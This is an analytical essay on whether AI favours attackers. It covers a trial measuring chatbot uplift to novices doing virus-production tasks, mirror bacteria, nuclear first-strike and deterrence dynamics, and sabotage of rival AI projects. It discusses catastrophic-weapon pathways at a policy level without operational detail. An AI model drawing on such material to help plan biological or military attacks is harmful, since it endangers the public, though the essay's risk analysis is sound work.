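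| Difference | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | Pathogens multiply on their own, while vaccines need development, approval and distribution |
| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defence costs billions |
| Range of threats | Attackers | There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an attacker needs only one |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | Attackers can try again, while one failure of defence could be disastrous |
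| Tools and knowledge | Defenders | Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and can work openly |

The four-to-one count only tallies reasons, so it does not show how large the attackers' advantage is. According to Turner, the study is also not mainly about AI. The claim that AI may tilt the balance further towards attackers rests on the expectation that defenders will lose their one advantage as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use. There is some support for this expectation in a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards against misuse.

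Defence may still be affordable despite the cost difference. COVID-19 cost the world economy well over $10 trillion by common estimates, so a $30 billion defence would be well worth the money if it prevented another such pandemic.

Speed and range matter most if defenders rely on vaccines and drugs, which usually work against only one disease or a few related ones. Speed and range matter less if the defence is already in place and works against many diseases.

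### How deadly a pathogen would have to be

Amodei thinks a biological attack could cause millions of casualties or more, but 10 million deaths would be less than 1% of the 1.2 billion needed to reach Bostrom's threshold. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died during the first two years of COVID-19, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic may have killed about 3%.

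Past pandemics have usually fallen well short of the threshold, but that does not mean future ones will. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, argue that the death toll from COVID-19 stayed as low as it did because the virus was only modestly lethal, not because governments controlled it. If they are right, the world's defences have not yet passed a serious test. People would presumably take stronger precautions against a much deadlier disease, but perhaps too late.

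So premise 2 is more plausible for pathogens than for cyberattacks, because nothing obvious limits the damage to a level civilisation could survive. But it requires someone able to make and spread a pathogen considerably worse than any that has struck the modern world.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provides the best evidence of how much practical skill it takes to make a biological weapon. The cult had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and a senior member who had studied virology at graduate school. It tried for several years to kill people with biological agents. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a roof in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because they had used a harmless strain. The cult did kill 14 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but it used nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The police then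 dismantled the organisation.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. One expert with access to a government laboratory therefore seems to have succeeded where a rich organisation of amateurs had failed, though neither attack used a contagious disease.

These cases show that money and determination are not enough, but they are too few to show how often a better-prepared group would fail. They also show that an attacker's tolerance for failure has limits, since Aum Shinrikyo could try again after each failed biological attack only because the police had not yet stopped it.

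Amodei fears that AI could supply the missing skill. He imagines an AI system guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. Whether that is realistic depends on how much laboratory skill a person can acquire from written advice.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory.

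The five tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions on how to do the work. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Almost nobody completed all three central tasks, and the AI group did no better than the other.

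| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The actual result was four people out of 77 against five out of 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both sets of predictions overestimated how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

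AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group took about six days less on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The chatbots were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

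After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Such an increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task, or a harmless substitute like the ones used here, is called uplift. The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high.

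Even a modest uplift per task could matter over a long project. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. If AI multiplied each chance by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold but still be only about 1.3%. The trial showed no such increase for the three central tasks together, but it was too small to rule one out. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

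The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention, combine the tasks into one project or spread anything. But they could not study outside the sessions, and they had only weeks, while a determined group could work for years.

The models are also more than a year old. Participants could use the best models then available from three companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks of the study. The companies' filters for dangerous biological requests were switched off, so they do not explain the low success rate.

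### What the companies claim

Amodei gives a higher estimate of uplift. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling falls within Hong and colleagues' interval and tripling falls outside it, although the two sets of tests may not have measured the same thing. By January 2026 he believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specialised training in biology, make a biological weapon from start to finish.

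Outsiders cannot check this claim from his essay, and publishing the full evidence might be dangerous. Other public statements by the companies are more cautious. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level, but could not rule it out.

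Results from written tests are more alarming than those from the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The novices in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but few got far enough to benefit. A person who does not know what has gone wrong may be unable to describe the problem or recognise a bad answer.

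Trained biologists would be better at both, so AI could help people with some expertise much more than it helps novices. The trial shows that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it provides no evidence about how much the same AI would have helped a trained biologist like Ivins.

AI can also help with the science. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI model to design a substantially new virus, though it infects only bacteria. Such designs often fail in the laboratory, but an attacker with expert help might eventually be able to look for a pathogen worse than any nature has produced, which would make the history of pandemics less reassuring.

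Attackers also have to want such a weapon, and Amodei considers the best objection to his view to be that they may not. Disease may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at a particular enemy, and months of careful work may take more patience than most violent loners have. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. But he points out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent a long time preparing, and he expects that sooner or later someone will want to kill as many people as possible.

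### Defences against diseases that nobody has seen

A vaccine developer has to know what the pathogen is, but a mask or an air filter works whether or not anyone has identified it. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal published on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on four kinds of defence meant to work even against unknown engineered pathogens: protective equipment, buildings with physical barriers and sterilisation, early warning systems that can detect any pathogen, and rapid development of medical treatments. Its reasoning is that wealthy countries have largely stopped waterborne diseases, while airborne ones still cause pandemics.

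Physical defences do not have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, the epidemic shrinks once defenders prevent more than

1 − 1/*R*

of those infections. For *R* = 3 this is about 67%, and for *R* = 10 it is 90%. Two measures that each prevented half of all infections, such as better masks and cleaner air, would together prevent 75% if they worked independently. That would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

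The claim that defenders must prevent every failure is weaker for pathogens, because one infected person who gets through does not start a pandemic if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Masks are therefore useful even if they sometimes fail, whereas a program with one remaining flaw may be completely open to attack.

Even measures that only slow a disease down can save many lives. In the earlier example, infections doubled every week and reached about 2 million after 100 days. If physical defences made them double every two weeks instead, there would be only about 14,000 infections when the first vaccine was ready.

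Earlier detection helps for the same reason. If infections double every week, defenders who find the disease two weeks sooner face a quarter as many infections when they start to respond. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND study, models three ways of finding an unknown disease by reading all the genetic material in a sample. One begins when people show symptoms, another begins when wearable sensors pick up signs of illness, and the third tests the environment continuously.

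Some of these defences look cheap. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that organisations receiving certain federal funds keep at least one reusable respirator, a close-fitting mask with replaceable filters, for each critical worker. If there were 50 million such workers and each respirator cost $50, the masks would cost $2.5 billion. Storage, fitting and training would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. The respirators could also let the people who run power stations and deliver food keep working during one.

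Protecting every building would cost far more. Nielsen repeats a comparison that he believes Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risks, made first. Laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne pathogens costs within a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, and both are very roughly $1,000 per square foot. Nielsen calls the comparison slightly tongue-in-cheek, but he takes it to mean that societies might be able to secure all their buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

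The comparison makes such protection sound more affordable than it is. San Francisco is one of the most expensive cities in the United States, and much of what buyers pay there is for land. At $1,000 per square foot, rebuilding 140 million American homes of 1,000 square feet each would cost $140 trillion, more than four times the country's yearly GDP. Most other countries would be even less able to afford it. The figure is better read as an upper limit on the cost of a very high level of protection. Better ventilation and filters would cost much less, but it is less certain how well they would work against a severe pandemic.

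These defences also have to be in place before an attack. A government that ordered respirators after an outbreak began would face the same delays as a vaccine maker. Preparing in advance might discourage some attackers, since a weapon that would probably fail is less attractive. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) describes an August 2026 report in which RAND made a similar case for treating preparedness as a deterrent. Preparedness would not deter people who misjudge their chances of success or do not care about them.

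Biology is clearly offence-dominant if defenders have to wait for a vaccine, but the case for offence dominance is much weaker if they have already paid for general protection. Little of that protection is in place today, and building it would take years. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a pathogen that someone could make soon, even if defence would be affordable in the long run.

### Mirror bacteria

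General defences might not be enough against mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. The immune systems and predators that limit ordinary bacteria rely on the shapes of molecules, so they might not recognise or digest mirror bacteria.

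If so, mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water as well as people. Air filters would not protect crops or forests. In the worst case Amodei describes, the bacteria could destroy all life on Earth. He adds that there is substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could make them and what they would do.

Scientists came across this danger during ordinary research, so no attacker had to look for it. Mirror molecules might make useful medicines, because the body would break them down more slowly, and some biologists hoped to build whole mirror cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Several of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project after studying the risks.

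The case of mirror bacteria supports premise 2, because it suggests that something far worse than a natural pandemic may be possible. It also shows that scientists can recognise such a danger before it exists and decide not to create it. They had time because creating the bacteria was difficult. A technical report published with the warning estimated that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades.

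Amodei thinks that an AI system far more capable than today's might greatly shorten the time it takes to discover how to make mirror bacteria. AI might also have noticed the danger sooner, which would have given scientists more time. But everyone able to make the bacteria would still have to agree not to, and if AI reduced 20 years of research to two, scientists and governments would have only two years to reach that agreement.

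## Whether AI would make relations among states less stable

Small groups would need AI's help to get catastrophic weapons, but several governments already have them. The danger with governments is that AI might weaken their reasons for not using these weapons.

### The security dilemma

When a state buys tanks because it fears an invasion, its neighbour can see the tanks but not the reason for them. Tanks that can stop an invasion can also carry one out, so the neighbour buys tanks as well. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a war. This is the security dilemma, which Jervis thought was worst when attack is easy.

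*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) describes ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Van Evera calls offence dominant whenever conquest is easier than usual, because he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence. One of the ten is that easy conquest increases the reward for striking first. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's 1:2 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage. That could decide the war if attackers need only a 1.5:1 advantage to conquer, but it would gain the state little if they need 3:1.

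Easy conquest also gives a declining state a reason to fight now rather than later. It makes governments more secretive too, because a leaked secret could allow an enemy to conquer them. This secrecy leads rivals to misjudge each other.

Van Evera tested his theory on Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789 and ancient China. He concludes that the offence–defence balance has a large effect on the risk of war, and that leaders' beliefs about it have an even larger one. Three histories are a small sample, and deciding how strong attack looked to past leaders takes a good deal of judgement. Fearon raised the theoretical objection in 1995 that states should be more careful to avoid war when conquest is easy, because a war could end in total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers have reasoned that way.

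The First World War is the best-known case of states mistakenly believing that attackers had the advantage. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, whose army took longer to assemble. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. A Russian head start would ruin the plan, so Germany declared war on Russia two days later and soon invaded Belgium to reach France. French generals also believed in attack, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. By the end of the year, the armies in the west were dug into trenches, and neither side could break through.

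If German leaders had understood how strong defence was, they could have waited behind their own borders at much less risk. Some historians doubt that German leaders were so sure of a quick victory, since several generals privately feared a long war. These historians put more weight on Germany's fear of Russia's growing army. But that fear also depended on believing that a stronger Russia could one day overrun Germany.

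### Why an intermediate advantage may be the worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that easier conquest makes states worse off only up to a point. In their mathematical model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate advantage. They do somewhat better than this worst case when offence has an overwhelming advantage.

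In the simplest version, the payoffs imply that attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile if

*p* × *w* > δ(1 − *a*) + γ/2

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of winning, and *w* is the yearly value of victory, which includes the loser's territory and an end to arms spending. The right-hand side is what the attacker gives up, which is its future income after arms spending, *a*, and its half of the issues in dispute, γ. The factor δ is the weight the attacker gives to next year's income compared with this year's.

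Suppose *w* is 1.45 times the state's yearly resources, δ is 0.9 and γ is 0.2. If both states spend 20% of their resources on arms, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 57%. If they spend 40%, that threshold falls to 44%, because staying at peace takes twice as large a share of their resources.

As offence gets stronger, states have to spend more on arms to deter each other, so even peace gets worse. Arms are most valuable when a state has the same chance of winning whether it attacks or defends, because the size of its army then matters more than who attacks. Wars at that point are large, long and destructive. If offence becomes much stronger than that, a bigger army makes less difference, so states spend less on arms and wars end quickly. The winner then has no rival to arm against. Bressler and his co-authors cite Japan, where warlords fought for over a century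 because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and military organisation let three leaders unify the country by about 1600, and a long peace followed.

They urge caution about this result, because leaders have often overestimated how well attacking would work. Austria-Hungary expected to defeat Serbia quickly in 1914, and Iraq expected the same against Iran in 1980, but both ended up in long wars.

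The model is about conquest, whereas today's world is mildly offence-dominant mainly because doing damage costs less than preventing it. Destroying a city does not conquer it, so better missiles or pathogens don't bring the benefits of a short war that leaves one state in charge. In conquest, nuclear powers are near the safe end of the curve, where each step towards offence makes them worse off. Some states without nuclear weapons may be nearer the middle. A large shift towards offence could in theory improve their average prospects, but only through a war in which one of them disappears.

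Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

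### How a shield can threaten a rival

Second-strike capability protects even weak states from conquest. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but little ability to force its government to do anything it strongly opposes. A growing economic lead from AI might therefore give a country less power over nuclear rivals than it expects.

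Anything that threatens a state's ability to retaliate can endanger peace between nuclear powers, even if it looks defensive. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads and its rival builds a shield that stops 80% of incoming ones. If the state launched all 300, 60 would get through, so the shield could not save the rival's cities. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 90% of the warheads, only 30 would be left to fire back, and about 6 would get through. The shield is therefore most useful to the rival if it attacks first. Better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers is dangerous for the same reason, although it destroys nothing by itself.

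Specialists disagree about how useful an imperfect first strike would be. Winter-Levy explains that most academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If more governments took that view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect first strike possible.

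### Whether AI could prevent retaliation

An attacker could try to destroy its rival's weapons, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with all three but probably not enough.

| Task | How AI could help | Why it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint signals | Seawater blocks radar, the sea is noisy, and decoys can play recordings of a submarine |
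| Finding mobile launchers | Searching images fast enough to shrink the area to attack | Crews can use netting and dummy vehicles, and move at night or under cloud |
| Disabling command networks | Finding flaws in their software | States have backup systems and bunkers 700 metres underground |
| Stopping missiles | Telling warheads from decoys and designing better interceptors | Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and attacks can come from unexpected directions |

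The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60%. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. This calculation assumes the ten attempts are independent. A breakthrough in tracking that worked on every submarine would improve the attacker's odds, and a hidden fault in the tracking system would worsen them.

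Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Fearon is doubtful mainly because nobody can rehearse such an attack. It would involve thousands of steps, many dependent on hardware, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's secrets. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable even for a superintelligent system. Winter-Levy is less sure that it is intractable. But a defender can make the problem harder with cheap decoys and random movements, without needing AI as good as the attacker's.

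This is a strong argument against a deliberate first strike in peacetime, because a leader would be risking the country on an untested plan. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might prefer an unreliable first strike to waiting.

### If one country gets far ahead

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can build missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, along with satellites and underwater drones to track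 submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s.

His figures suggest that this would be hard. Research and administration account for roughly 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so eliminating all of it would make their products only two or three times cheaper. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive for similar reasons. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Savings on parts could therefore bring the total reduction closer to tenfold. But his example needs a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

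The lead would also have to last for the years the country would need to build and launch all this equipment. Open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests, and a rival with enough computers could use them to design cheaper missiles and decoys.

Faster research could still leave defenders with obsolete equipment. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one's first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any similar progress in hiding submarines. But it shows how the exposure window could arise between states,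 because a navy cannot replace its submarines as fast as researchers can improve the methods for finding them.

The attacker also has slow physical work to do, since new sensors have to cover a great deal of ocean. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would probably notice such a network and have time to respond. They might not notice if AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data that a country already collected. That kind of advance worries him more, because one side could be vulnerable for a time without knowing it.

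### The dangers of protecting a deterrent

States can protect their deterrents in ways that increase the risk of accidental war. They can let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, in case an attack cuts off the leadership, or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better tracking will push nuclear powers towards such hair-trigger alert and lead them to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

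*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses a 2019 proposal by the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system for nuclear retaliation. Such a system could deter a deliberate attack by making retaliation more certain. But a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 would be more dangerous if no person had time to question it.

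New weapons can have mixed effects too. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly for a long time and approach from unexpected directions. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that it could help Russia get past American missile defences and so preserve its ability to retaliate. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, the United States might mistake the launch for the start of an attack. Russia's other nuclear forces are large and varied, and experts do not expect its ability to retaliate to collapse soon, so the extra security may not be worth this risk.

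### Deterrence by sabotage

States that feared a rival's AI could also try to stop its development. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would bid for dominance through AI because it would know that others would sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoiled the training of a model and, in an extreme case, extend to bombing data centres.

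They reason that rivals lose whether the project succeeds or fails, because success might give one state weapons that nobody else could resist, and everyone is in danger if the developers lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the leading powers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states agree in advance on how a conflict over AI would escalate, make data centres more transparent to rivals and build them far from cities.

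An important weakness of the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, the attack itself. A bid for dominance through AI would be gradual and look much like ordinary commercial research, so rivals would have to decide when it had gone too far. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. Rivals that acted too early would be attacking a project that might never have threatened them, while waiting too long might mean the attack achieved nothing because, as Pimpale notes, the capable systems would already exist.

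The forms of sabotage least likely to start a war may also be poor deterrents. A state can deny carrying out a cyberattack, and the victim may recover from it. Bombing a data centre would do more damage but would probably start a war. Mueller points out that attacks that take few resources are hard to deter, because the attacker loses little if they fail. The result might be constant low-level sabotage rather than restraint.

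Rivals may not want to stop the leading country. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them, in which case it would do more spying than sabotage. And if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a nuclear power has much less reason to risk war by attacking a rival's data centre. But leaders could still attack if they wrongly believed that deterrence would fail. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb. So sabotage is a plausible response to a rival's progress in AI, but it is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

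### When rivals cannot judge each other's strength

Rapid military change can be dangerous even if it favours neither attack nor defence. States often avoid war because both sides can see roughly who would win, and the weaker one gives way. If each side believes it is stronger, neither has a reason to give way. Van Evera lists such mutual overconfidence as one of the dangers of arms races, in which rapid military change confuses leaders' estimates of relative power.

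AI could make such estimates go out of date much faster. If research went ten times faster than normal, two-year-old information about a rival's weapons would miss the equivalent of twenty years of progress. A government would also have to watch many fields at once, since an advance in any of them might matter. AI itself is hard to observe because software, unlike missiles, gives satellites little to count.

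In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger and that a long, secretive approach to AGI would be worse than a fast one that rivals could observe. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react in a crisis. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous. Nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines and other ways of managing crises, but he expects that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Automated forces might also escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening.

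Kreps is right that better information can calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. But this example shows a benefit of visibility, not of speed, and Kreps's argument depends on both. A government that thinks it is ahead may prefer to keep its progress secret, and one that is behind may not believe what its rival discloses.

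Uncertainty can also discourage war. Fearon notes that if AI made it easier to break into military computers, no government could be sure that its own weapons would work, so starting a war would be riskier. But while leaders who doubt their own forces have a reason to wait, uncertainty about how strong a rival will be next year can give them a reason to attack now. Faster research would increase both kinds of doubt, and doubt about a rival's future strength would be more dangerous if one country seemed about to gain a lead that others could not reverse.

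## What would make AI different from earlier technologies

Printing let scientists share their results, universities trained more scientists, and electricity and computers gave them better instruments. Each sped up research in nearly every field, including those that produce weapons, and civilisation survived. One objection AI Impacts lists to its own argument is that many technologies speed up progress and AI is not clearly worse than the others.

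Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it is useful in most industries, keeps improving for a long time and makes other inventions more valuable. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI meets all three conditions, as the steam engine and electricity did. Anyone who expects AI to be more dangerous than these earlier technologies therefore has to point to something they lacked. Large effects are not enough, because, as AI Impacts points out, electricity production has enormous effects on the world, yet nobody considers power companies an existential risk.

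### How reassuring the precedents are

Earlier accelerators helped to produce a weapon that could devastate civilisation. University-trained physicists designed the atomic bomb, and the plants that enriched its uranium used huge amounts of electricity. One of the first jobs for ENIAC, an early American computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Only a few governments built nuclear weapons, partly because doing so required scarce materials and large-scale industry. The precedents therefore show that the world can survive a general accelerator while such restraints hold. However, there are few precedents, and people can only look back on accelerators that their ancestors survived.

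These technologies mostly strengthened states. *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares the military effects of AI and electricity, notes that electricity increased the capacity to produce arms by making industry more productive. That could help a government with factories but not a lone attacker.

Earlier technologies also took effect slowly. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites research showing that growth was lower after electricity and information technology arrived than in the decades just before. The gains took decades, which gave governments time to adapt. AI may also spread slowly through the economy, but a dangerous discovery could come from a single laboratory.

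### Breadth, speed and copying

Scientists in every field already use computers, so being useful in many fields would not by itself make AI different. Amodei argues that computers are general only in a limited sense, because they far exceed people at arithmetic but cannot on their own do most of what a human mind can do. A chemist with a computer still has to decide what to calculate and interpret the answer, and advanced AI might do both.

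AI is probably broader than earlier technologies, but breadth alone favours neither side, because vaccine developers and police can use a broad technology too. Breadth matters mainly because dangerous discoveries might happen in more fields, though each discovery could itself be quite narrow. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that a technology with few economic uses can still have an extreme effect on one important part of life. Nuclear weapons are a good example.

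The difference in speed could be much larger. Amodei imagines a future AI system that runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, which is roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world.

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* suggests that such a surge of effort might uncover several potentially world-ending technologies in quick succession. Even without such a surge, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission. Governments have spent 80 years learning to live with nuclear weapons. If three comparable weapons appeared within five years, governments would have to divide the same experts, money and diplomatic attention among them.

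The same surge could also uncover defences, so speed favours attackers mainly where defences are slow to deploy. AI Impacts adds that AI could speed up human decision-making. An AI could draft a regulation in minutes, but legislators and courts would still need time to consider it unless they were willing to trust the AI.

Printing made knowledge cheap to copy, but readers cannot learn from a book why their own experiment failed. AI makes it cheap to copy the ability to apply knowledge. This helps defenders too, and most of the copies would presumably work for law-abiding people, since they vastly outnumber attackers.

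Copying AI models helps attackers most when it defeats an attempt to restrict access. Nobody can reliably recover every copy of a stolen model, whereas police can recover a stolen bomb. Keeping models secure may be difficult. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that even organisations that spend heavily on security, including the CIA and Google, have had severe breaches.

### Expertise for people who lack it

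In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because these technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials. Amodei builds on this warning, arguing that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that people with one may be less likely to have the other. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people may lack the skill and discipline to do it, but AI could supply the skill.

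This seems to conflict with evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed will be very able, even if most people with the motive are not. He expects that many less able people would attack if AI removed the need for skill, and compares this to school shootings, which take little skill. His reply works for complicated attacks, but it would not explain a high level of education among people who carry out simple ones, since anyone can carry those out.

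If Amodei is right, this difference favours attackers. Governments and hospitals already employ experts, so AI would add to the expertise they have, but it would give some attackers an ability they lacked.

### Counting capable attackers

Invented figures can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause mass destruction, which is 800 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 has the skill to cause it, and that skill and motive are independent. The expected number of people with both is then 800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.008. About 80,000 people have the skill, but probably none of them wants to use it this way.

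Now suppose AI gives the skill to one person in 100. The expected number of capable attackers rises to 8, and the chance of at least one rises from about 0.8% to more than 99.9%, even though nobody has become more violent.

The whole increase comes from the assumption that AI makes the skill a thousand times more common. No public evidence shows an effect close to that size, and in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 chatbots, novices with AI completed the central tasks no more often than those without it. The figure of one in 100 is a guess, although future systems may be far more helpful.

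The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Expected attackers before AI | Expected attackers after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.008 | 8 |
| Before AI, skilled people are ten times less likely to want mass destruction | 0.0008 | 8 |
| Original figures, but only one in ten capable attackers can get the materials | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| The same shortage of materials, and police catch nine in ten of the rest | 0.00008 | 0.08 |

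If skilled people are less likely to want to attack, the world is safer today, but AI could remove more of that protection by giving skills to people who lack them. In the second row, the number of attackers grows 10,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold. In some groups, skill and motive could instead be positively correlated. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, recruited scientists. If such recruitment is common, there are more capable attackers today, and AI would increase their number by a smaller proportion.

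AI might not remove the correlation completely, since many violent people may lack the patience to follow its instructions. If only one in 1,000 of the 800 could use the AI's help, the expected number would be 0.8 rather than 8.

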